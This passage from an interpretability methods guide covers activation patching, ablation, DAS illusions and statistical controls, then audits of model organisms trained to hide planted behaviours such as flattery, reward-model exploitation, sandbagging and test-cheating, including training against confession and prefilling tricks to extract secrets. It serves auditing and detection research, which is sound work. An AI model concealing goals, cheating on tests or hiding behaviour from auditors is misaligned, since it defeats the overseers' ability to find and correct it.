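| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch in: clean A in the changed run | Nothing recovered | Behaviour restored |
| Patch out: changed A in the clean run | Behaviour lost | Nothing lost |

So a researcher who only patches in will miss A when the model needs both components, and one who only patches out will miss A when either one is enough. "Sufficient" here means only that patching in a component's clean activation restores the behaviour. A late component can be sufficient in this sense even though the model normally needs several earlier components to produce that activation, because the patched activation was already computed from clean inputs.

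### Three kinds of ablation

Ablation, unlike patching, needs no matched prompt. There are three common versions:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.
- Resampled ablation replaces it with its value on another text.

Suppose one entry of an activation is 50 on English text and 52 on French text. Setting it to zero changes it by 50 or more, and later layers may depend on it being roughly 50 whatever the language. If the model then breaks down, the researcher has learned little about how it handles French. Mean ablation avoids such a large change, but an average can also be a state that no text produces. For example, the model's representations of the days of the week lie on a circle, so their average is near the centre, where there is no day. Resampling always gives a value that the model computes on some text, but it may not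 fit with the rest of the run.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between matched prompts in most situations. When a researcher can't write a matched prompt, resampling from several texts is probably the safest choice.

### When other components compensate

A component can matter a lot but seem unimportant when ablated. For example, if a text introduces Mary and John and stops at the point where John gives something to someone, GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Mary", partly because "name mover" heads copy the right name to the end. When researchers ablate one of these heads, backup heads that normally do little make up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which they made up for about 70% of it. At that rate, ablating a head that contributes 2 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6, though Heimersheim and Nanda note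 that an effect of this size is usually still visible. A proposed circuit can also seem complete when it isn't. Some heads consistently push against the right answer, so a circuit that omits them can match the full model's performance even if it is missing half of the heads that help.

Changing two components together can expose compensation. Let y(A, B) be the output, with 1 for a clean component and 0 for a changed one. The researcher measures B's effect with A clean and again with A changed, then compares them:

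[y(0, 1) − y(0, 0)] − [y(1, 1) − y(1, 0)]

If either component alone is enough, this is (1 − 0) − (1 − 1) = 1. Changing one component at a time would show no effect for either.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, applied this test to two connected heads in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the Mary and John task. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. This supports measuring the heads in this circuit separately, but it covers only one connection in a small model, and the researchers call the result exploratory. They also analysed 185 runs, across three models, that each patched a pair of attention blocks. In 171 of these runs, the interaction they expected was over ten times easier to detect by patching both blocks together than by patching one at a time.

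### Switching on a dormant pathway

Every patched run mixes activations from one text with activations from another, a combination the model may never produce on its own. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe work by Grant and colleagues (2026), who found that these unnatural states can be harmless but can also activate pathways that are normally inactive.

The problem is more serious when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. If v is a direction of length one, this kind of patch replaces the part of activation h along v with the corresponding part of another activation, g:

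h → h + (v · g − v · h) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 times the second unit plus the third. The network therefore returns x, apparently through the third unit. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

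| Run | Hidden state | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1, no patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, third unit patched | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the sum of the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third unit, even though it doesn't change that unit. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and patching along a mixture of the first and second units transfers that difference to the second unit, which no input ever activates.

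They found something similar in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They wanted a direction that carried the order of the two names, so that patching along it would make the model answer "John". The table shows how much of the model's preference for "Mary" each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers "John" on average.

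| Location | Whole activation | Trained direction | Same direction, without the part that can't affect the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside one MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after that layer | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the trained direction in the MLP had a large effect, even though patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero also eliminated most of the effect. The matrix maps at least three quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP to zero, so many directions can combine a part that affects the output with a part that can't. In the residual stream, the part that can't affect the output was approximated from what three name mover heads read, but the direction there passed both checks.

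### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label. They argue that in the three-unit network, the test would also call the genuine direction, that of the third unit, an illusion, because removing the part that can't affect the output leaves a patch that moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. Their calculation uses the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, both the genuine direction and the suspicious one bring the output to 5. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units swaps the directions' roles.

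The disagreement about GPT-2 is more substantial. Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as finding nothing. But several components can contribute to the same behavior, so a consistent 47% shift from one of them would matter if it were real. Wu and colleagues also object that a second experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained that way may only produce one answer, so researchers should train on many examples and test on different ones. The experiment on names did test on new names and templates.

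Makelov and colleagues report in an appendix that they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction inside it, with an even stronger effect. Since such a direction can be found in a random MLP, finding one in the trained MLP isn't evidence of what it learned.

A simple check suggested by this dispute is to patch the whole activation at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. On a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer 2.98 times as far as replacing the entire review. DAS had been trained to move the answer as far as possible. When they trained it to match the effect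 of replacing the whole input instead, most of the excess effect disappeared across fourteen models.

A direction isn't necessarily wrong if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. This also happened with the residual-stream direction that passed the other checks (140.7% against 123.6%). The three-unit network shows that a wrong direction can have an effect of the right size. The clearest warning is a direction that has an effect where patching the whole activation has none. The same mathematics implies that, under some simplifying assumptions, a plain difference of means won't have a larger effect than the whole activation, which is a good reason to try one before training a direction.

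### Several explanations for one network

Even if an explanation passes every check, another may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. In one that had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, they found many subnetworks that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a given subnetwork. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they found two that matched the network perfectly under interventions, and each could be mapped to more than one set of neurons.

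This is an exhaustive search of toy networks, not a proof about language models. It assumes that the explanation is a circuit of true-or-false variables, judged only by the usual standards of matching the network's outputs and its responses to interventions. Larger networks have more room for alternative explanations, but nobody can list them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even smaller example. Units A and B both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who ablates B finds that A alone explains the output, and someone who ablates A finds the same for B. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't settle which is right. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the explanation that uses only A, which leaves the explanation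 that uses both units. Adding more kinds of intervention can only shorten the list of explanations that fit.

The result therefore casts doubt on claims that a circuit is *the* mechanism, but not on a claim that swapping one direction changes "Austin" to "Sacramento" on a given set of prompts. That second claim can be true whatever other explanations exist.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

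To check whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers look for a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's intermediate values. They then change a value through the mapping and see whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

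- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every output is reachable from some activation at each layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if an activation still contains the whole input, a complicated enough mapping can decode the input, run the algorithm, and select an activation that produces the required output. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the mapping did.

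The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The experiments are more worrying because non-linear mappings for the Mary and John task reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples in Pythia models with random weights. They also succeeded on small trained models that couldn't do the task, even though the theorem assumes a network that can.

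Linear mappings did much worse on the random models and came close to perfect only in the fully trained one, so a successful linear mapping gives information about the network. Considering only linear mappings also seems to exclude little so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although some of the linear representations have several dimensions. But a successful linear mapping isn't conclusive, because DAS is linear and, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, earlier researchers had found that it produces some effect even in a newly initialised model.

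### Controls for any method

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance.

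A more careful version compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 random copies. Every trained layer scored well above chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Random layers probably preserve some information about individual words, which would also explain the tidy-looking latents that sparse autoencoders find in random networks. Some findings survive this control. When probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, random layers lowered the share of variance explained from about 0.45 at the input to 0.38, and the trained model's later layers did clearly better than that.

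To turn such a comparison into a p-value, count how many of n controls score at least as well as the real model:

p = (1 + number of controls that score as well) / (1 + n)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained model, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

The right control depends on the method. A model with random weights is a useful control for any method that fits something to activations. Probes also need random labels, and steering needs random vectors. For a lens, the researcher can apply the same random rotation to all the activations, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them but destroys their relation to the vocabulary. For patching, a good control is an activation from a prompt with different wording but the same answer, which should leave the model's answer unchanged.

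Control prompts, which lack the property being tested, are useful for every method. If a reading suggests that the model represents the prompt as a possible trick, the researcher can write ten prompts that match the original in length, format and topic but contain no trick, and count how often the same reading appears.

Trying new prompts of the original kind shows whether the finding holds beyond the examples that suggested it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head". On 150 examples of more varied text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

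Before looking at the new prompts, the researcher should write down the prediction, the layer, the measure, and the result that would count as a failure. Kadu and colleagues did this for their two heads, then repeated the test on 24 new prompts. The change in the later head's effect was again small enough to meet both of their size criteria in all eight sentence templates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical framework. Stuck researchers can therefore look at anything in any order, as long as they then test their guess on new data.

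### Sixty thousand readings

Looking at everything makes coincidences almost certain. A lens applied to a model with 60 layers and a text of 100 tokens, showing the top ten tokens each time, gives

60 × 100 × 10 = 60,000 readings

Suppose a suggestive word such as "fake" has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any one reading for reasons unrelated to the researcher's question. In 60,000 readings, it would appear about six times on average by luck. If the readings were independent, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 99.8%. A researcher who would have been equally struck by "trick", "test" or "lie" should expect more of these chance hits.

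Readings from nearby layers aren't independent, because the residual stream changes gradually from layer to layer. Chance hits therefore tend to occur at several layers in a row, so seeing "fake" at eight consecutive layers may be closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

Researchers can correct for the search directly, but the resulting threshold is strict. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each reading would have to be less likely than 0.05/60,000 by luck, or about 1 in 1.2 million. Narrowing the search on new data is easier. If the word first appeared around layer 35 at the end of the question, the researcher can look for it only there, at five layers and one position, on 20 new prompts. That is 1,000 readings, in which the word would appear by luck 0.1 times on average. If it appears on 12 of the 20 prompts and on none of 20 matched controls, the result is worth testing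 with patching.

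## Comparisons on models with a planted secret

Controls can show that a finding is unlikely to be a coincidence, but not which method finds the truth fastest. To rank methods, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, and for an ordinary model nobody does. If a lens shows "fake" on some prompt but a sparse autoencoder has no matching latent active, either could be wrong. Researchers therefore train model organisms, which are models with a known hidden property, and count how often an auditor finds the property with each method.

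### How to plant a secret

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest set of model organisms, *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

They planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, plus 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour, and this was enough to make it behave that way.

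Models trained like this often confess when asked, which makes the audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues collected prompts that drew out confessions and trained the models to answer them without revealing their secrets. They trained half of the models only on the cleaned-up answers and the other half with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. It was harder to get the KTO models to reveal their secrets. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

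### The auditing game

In the first well-known contest of this kind, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to hide this. They then gave it to four teams of human auditors who didn't know what its objective was. Three teams found the objective, using some mix of behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

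Four teams are too few to rank methods, especially when the successful teams could each use several. The game is decent evidence that searching the training data is worthwhile when it is available. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reported that agents using natural language autoencoders beat the baselines at auditing an intentionally misaligned model, even without access to its training data.

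The Jacobian lens also gave suggestive readings on models like these. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in the lens on a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" on one inclined to write malicious code. But researchers picked out these words by hand, and "bias" is much easier to notice among hundreds of readings when you know what the model learned.

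Once a human team has learned a model's secret, it can't repeat the audit. Later comparisons mostly use language models as auditors, since they can repeat it any number of times with no memory of the secret.

### Secret words, instructions and facts

In May 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Prompting and interpretability both recovered the word. That October, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, set up a wider comparison with three kinds of secret:

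| What the model hides | Model | Auditor | What the auditor must guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A word, such as "gold" | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 4B | The word, in one guess |
| The user's gender, which it assumes in its advice | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 4B | Male or female |
| An instruction encoded in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | The instruction, in five guesses |

The auditors are deliberately weaker than the models they audit. The third auditor also can't decode the hidden instruction by itself; if it could, the test would be invalid.

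The model's answers to ordinary questions already contain clues to its secret. Adding readings from the logit lens or an SAE raised the auditor's success in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the model before fine-tuning. These didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, except that Llama could already decode a little of the hidden instruction before it was fine-tuned.

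They also tested prompts that ask for the secret directly, which the models mostly refuse to answer. On these, prompting tricks clearly outperformed the lens and the SAE. One trick is prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer ("My secret is:") and lets the model finish the sentence. Another has the model write the user's next message, on the theory that the model learned to keep its secret only when speaking as the assistant. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time when the secret was the user's gender or the encoded instruction. The lens and the SAE also beat reading the transcript alone, but by a smaller margin.

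Their explanation is that a model can refuse to name the user's gender without thinking about gender at all, so its activations may contain no information about it. That suggests reading the activations when the model has to use the suspected information. For example, they should reveal more when the user asks what to wear to a wedding than when the user asks "what's my gender?"

Nearly every method failed to recover the secret word on direct prompts, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the word's English token. Prefilling worked noticeably better when combined with a request for the word in another language.

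Lists of tokens helped the auditors more than descriptions of SAE latents did, which is unsurprising when the secret is a single word or close to it. The way Cywiński and colleagues chose latents is useful in any case. They scored each latent by

score = (average activation on the prompt) × log(1 / share of all tokens on which it is active)

A latent with an average activation of 2 that is active on a tenth of all tokens scores 2 × 2.3 = 4.6. A latent with an average activation of 1 that is active on one token in 10,000 ranks higher, with a score of 1 × 9.2 = 9.2. This scoring removes most of the punctuation and grammar latents that otherwise fill the top of the list.

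### AuditBench

In these tests the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, but Sheshadri and colleagues told theirs only that the model had some planted behaviour. Their auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in each configuration it had at most one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them described the behaviour. The agent ran 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

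| Tool, in addition to chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

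In raw text completion, the model continues text outside the chat format. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied inputs, runs them and returns the results. The helper accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

Five of the tools needed access to activations: the logit lens, an SAE, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. Whether they helped depended on how the secret was planted. On models that had learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On the matching models that had learned it from conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without them. With KTO, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The oracle and one kind of steering worked best. The logit lens and the SAE helped little on any type of model.

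These results are discouraging for interpretability, but the lens, the SAE and the oracle were at a disadvantage because they were limited to activations from 50 generic prompts at a single layer. If a behaviour appears only when someone from Anthropic asks for feedback, a generic prompt may never trigger it. A researcher who is stuck usually already has the puzzling prompt and can apply the lens to it.

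Prompting is not always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access (inputs and outputs only) was insufficient to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Evidence the agent didn't use

The researchers had tuned their tools on less demanding tests, which measured only whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

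The agent sometimes made little use of its tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When the agent had prefilling, it often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools could also distract the agent. With Petri's summaries, it found the model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them spent those questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering caused a different problem, because steered models often admitted to bad behaviours they didn't have.

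The third reason is that the agent can fail to follow up on a good clue. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tried an impossible problem.

A tool can make a large difference when its clues readily suggest what to ask the model. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 using the SAE, which showed latents about AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs using the oracle and in 15 using either of two prompting tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case as an illustration from a large number of combinations.

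Some of the gap is probably because the agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A stronger agent, or a person, might have thought of the impossible problem.

### Do planted secrets flatter the tools?

The main objection to all these comparisons is that fine-tuning on a narrow subject may leave traces that are unusually easy to read. Suppose every fine-tuning text is about gold. The model can improve its predictions by adding the same push towards "gold" to every activation, whatever the input. A researcher could then recover the push by running unrelated text through the model before and after fine-tuning:

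d = mean(h_after − h_before)

A lens applied to d, or perhaps to any activation, would show "gold". The researcher would learn what the fine-tuning data was about, but very little about whether the lens can find a secret that a model acquired in ordinary training.

Minder and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and it inferred the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares weights instead. It shows that subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeping only the strongest direction of each resulting matrix is enough to isolate the planted behaviour.

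Cywiński and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that this can distort a comparison, because they had to correct their own. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word and assumed-gender models only on data related to the secret. The activations became biased towards the secret, and interpretability methods looked "unrealistically effective" on the secret word. They then mixed in ten times as many unrelated chat examples. A constant push towards "gold" would make a model worse at predicting these examples, so training on them penalizes that push in unrelated text. The results described above come from the corrected models.

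AuditBench deals with the problem by varying how the models are trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and then had KTO training. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points, so the ranking in the table mostly disappears.

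The objection applies to prompting too. Raw text completion with the helper model found 86.6% of the behaviours in the document-trained models with weaker confession training. This worked because those models had just learned to write documents describing the secret, and text completion prompts them to write more. A model that learned an unwanted behaviour through reinforcement learning has no such documents to reproduce.

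Even the hardest AuditBench models are narrow fine-tunes with one planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour that emerges on its own may be more spread out in a model and harder to find.

### Three readers on transcripts with nothing planted

One way around the problem is to use behaviours that nobody planted, although the correct answer is then less certain. An appendix to the Jacobian lens paper does this with six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. An investigating agent received each transcript with claims about what the model had represented internally (18 claims in total) and had to judge whether they were true. It could request a reading at any token position. Depending on the condition, the reading was the top 25 J-lens tokens, active SAE latents, or a description from a natural language autoencoder. A language model scored each answer out of ten, half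 for correctness and half for the evidence cited.

The J-lens did modestly better than the SAE on four claims and worse on one. It matched or slightly beat the autoencoder on four of the six transcripts. In one of these the model planned a rhyme, and in another it silently replaced a calculator's wrong answer with its own. It fell well behind on the other two:

| Transcript | J-lens | Autoencoder |
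| --- | --- | --- |
| The model answers an English message in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| A reward function pays for even numbers, the user asks for an odd one, and the model answers 42 | 4.5 | 10.0 |

In the first, one claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka. The agent answered no because no Russian-related tokens appeared in the J-lens that early. In the second, the agent had to decide whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent called suggestive but inconclusive. That seems fair from those three words alone, since a list of words rarely establishes a claim as specific as "the model suspects a test", though a sentence can state one directly.

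The autoencoder had a large advantage, though, because the correct answers came from the paper that introduced it. If the autoencoder invented the early Russian reading, the J-lens lost points for a correct answer. Invention is less likely in this case because the search of the training data described earlier found examples that explained the Russian. The J-lens was also limited to one layer, to match the earlier experiment, while the agent was instructed to trust ideas that appear at several layers. Gurnee and colleagues present the test as a check on whether the J-lens is viable for automated audits, and the J-lens did well for a method that takes so much less compute.

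They also compared how well the two methods detected when Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. Their J-lens score was the average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for a hundred unrelated words. It separated the positions that the autoencoder had flagged from the others with an AUC of 0.853. A second result is more useful, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. When researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look like real use, the J-lens score fell on all eleven, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

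### WorkspaceBench

Six transcripts are too few to support much of a ranking. WorkspaceBench, from autumn 2026, is far larger, with 3,356 questions in 27 families on subjects that include safety and logical reasoning. It measures how well a tool that turns activations into text can read the intermediate variables of a forward pass, like "Texas" in the Dallas prompt. In *the logit lens zoo*, a guide to logit lens variants since 2020, mischief (2026) recommends the benchmark's list of what a good tool of this kind should do.

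Questions about intermediate variables can be tested without fine-tuning the model, so there are no traces of narrow training. But they bring back two older difficulties. The model may reach the right answer without the expected intermediate step, in which case a tool that doesn't find the step is correct. And a tool that can reconstruct the input text from an activation may infer the step from that text, as Li and colleagues showed for factual questions. A good score also wouldn't show that a tool can find a disposition the model is hiding.

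### Agents that already know the answer

Published research also provides known answers. If an agent can reproduce what experts found in a model, perhaps researchers can trust it on models that nobody has studied. Haklay and colleagues tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 in this way. They gave it the attention heads and MLPs from six published circuits and asked it to use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns to work out what each component does. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the experts' explanations for the same circuit.

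The agent seemed competitive with the experts. It worked much as a person would, proposing three to five hypotheses at a time and designing experiments to distinguish between them, and it averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. But a single call to the same model did about as well, even though it was given a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments. Either the agent's experiments added little, or the score couldn't detect what they added.

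One reason to doubt the score is that Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published findings on at least one of the tasks, and it could infer other findings from superficial cues. On the Mary and John task, a model trained on the interpretability literature can guess, without examining any activations, that some heads copy names.

Explanations can also be scored as correct by chance. The experts had sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups, so an explanation matched to a group at random would be right between a seventh and half of the time. The experts' labels can be wrong too, as with the "previous-token head" that mostly attended to other tokens.

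Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two components do the same job, one should be able to replace the other, so an agent's descriptions should predict which components are interchangeable. An agent could still group the components correctly but describe the group wrongly. The researchers also say the test doesn't solve every problem they found.

Planted secrets have the same problem once they are published. AuditBench's 14 behaviours are public, so an agent trained on text from after its release might recognise PRISM-4 and list ten of the behaviours as its guesses. A simple control is to replace the tool's output with readings from a different model and see how often the agent still names the right behaviour.

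## Choosing what to try next

When methods are ranked by how well they uncover secrets planted in a model, the ranking changes with how the secret was planted. A stuck researcher therefore can't rely on these rankings to decide where to start, and their own situation is a better guide.

Lenses, activation readers and sparse autoencoders are useful when a researcher has no hypothesis, because they can reveal things the researcher didn't think to look for, though they also produce a lot of nonsense. Once the researcher has a hypothesis, they need a result that would be different if it were wrong, and prompts, probes, steering and patching are better for getting one.

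The choice of method also depends on whether the researcher can name the concept they want to study. If they can, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends building a dataset rather than searching a sparse autoencoder. A lack of labelled examples is rarely a reason to stop, since a language model can write a few hundred in minutes. It can be a reason to stop for properties like deception, where nobody is sure which label is right.

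The same method can take minutes on one model and weeks on another, depending on whether someone has already released the lens, autoencoder or transcoders it needs.

Speed matters because most attempts fail. Suppose a quick look takes 20 minutes and has a 1 in 5 chance of producing a useful clue. Five quick looks take 100 minutes and, if their outcomes are independent, have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of producing at least one. A single 100-minute experiment would need a 67% chance of success to be as good.

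The times in this table are rough estimates for a model that fits on one processor, using tools that already exist.

| Situation | First method | Second method | Time for both | Commonest false result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No access to the weights | Read many outputs | Change the prompt | 1–2 hours | A hidden motive, when the instructions were ambiguous |
| Weights available, but no guess | Read outputs and reasoning | Jacobian lens | 1–3 hours | A striking word that control prompts also produce |
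| The lens shows only fragments | Activation reader | Public sparse autoencoder | 1–2 hours | A detail the reader invented or inferred from the text |
| Concept named, no labelled examples | Difference of means from generated pairs | Steering with it | Half a day | Damaged text that a grader mistakes for the behaviour |
| Concept named, labelled examples exist | Classifier on the text alone | Linear probe | 1 hour | A shortcut in the dataset |
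| A probe works, but the model may not use the information | Patching between matched prompts | Ablation | 2–4 hours | No effect, because another component compensates |
| Unclear steps behind a one-token answer | Attribution graph | Swapping latents between prompts | Half a day | A route that the transcoder takes and the model doesn't |
| Behaviour appeared after fine-tuning | Search the training data | Compare activations before and after | 1–3 hours | The subject of the data, mistaken for the cause |

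### When to give up on an approach

Nanda's 2025 advice to newcomers includes some definite limits:

- After two hours without learning anything, switch to another approach.
- After two or three dead ends, it is fine to pick another problem.
- When out of ideas, set a timer for five minutes and list directions to try or things that could be happening.
- Before any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes, stop and look for a faster way to get the information.

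The two-hour limit applies to time spent without learning anything, and a prompt change that has no effect still counts as learning because it rules something out. Nanda wrote these rules for people doing practice projects of one to five days, who lose little by dropping one. Someone three months into a project shouldn't abandon it after three unproductive afternoons. He also thinks it is fine to pause for half a day to learn some background. Once a researcher has a guess, Nanda suggests spending another five minutes on how it could be false.

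Google DeepMind's team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. Its members try to step back every few days and ask what the main idea is. They recommend talking to someone outside the project when the two weeks are up, and extending the deadline only once if there is still no objective test of the findings.

All these numbers come from experience, not controlled studies. That experience may be biased, because researchers remember the months they wasted on a bad idea but never find out what an abandoned idea would have led to. The argument for checking progress at fixed times is stronger than the argument for any particular limit.

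### Method minimalism and proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's team calls its approach "method minimalism". The researcher starts with the simplest methods that might work (prompting, steering, probing, reading the chain of thought and prefilling) and tries something more complicated only when those have failed. When the team investigated shutdown resistance, it stopped after reading the chain of thought and prompting because those had answered the question. The team no longer thinks that methods based on a model's internals are inherently more rigorous.

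One of the team's examples, which it describes as stylised, is a project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin on what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They took text written by a reasoning model and measured, token by token, how much its predictions differed from those of the base model it came from. The predictions barely differed on most tokens, but they differed a lot at the starts of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to check its work. When they gave the base model the word "Wait", it continued fairly well, so they guessed that it could already backtrack but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when a steering vector should make the base model backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

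The team calls that final test a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for a goal the researcher can't measure directly. A focused project starts with a proxy task, while an exploratory project can find one at the end, even one as small as a prediction that a certain intervention will have a certain effect. The team wants the prediction to be about behaviour. For example, it considers "steering with a vector made from prompts about evaluations increases blackmail" better evidence than "this latent has a causal effect and its examples suggest awareness of evaluations".

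The team wishes it had worked this way sooner. For much of 2024 it judged sparse autoencoders by how sparsely and accurately they reconstructed activations. These scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

### An invented example

Suppose a company uses an open model to sort support emails into "urgent" and "not urgent", with a one-word answer. The model marks some emails about broken servers as not urgent. A researcher has spent a day looking at attention patterns and has no idea why the model makes this mistake.

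1. **Reading (30 minutes).** The researcher runs 40 of the missed emails 20 times each. The model is wrong in nearly every run, so this isn't chance. If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the model gets most of them right, so the written reasoning doesn't reveal the cause.
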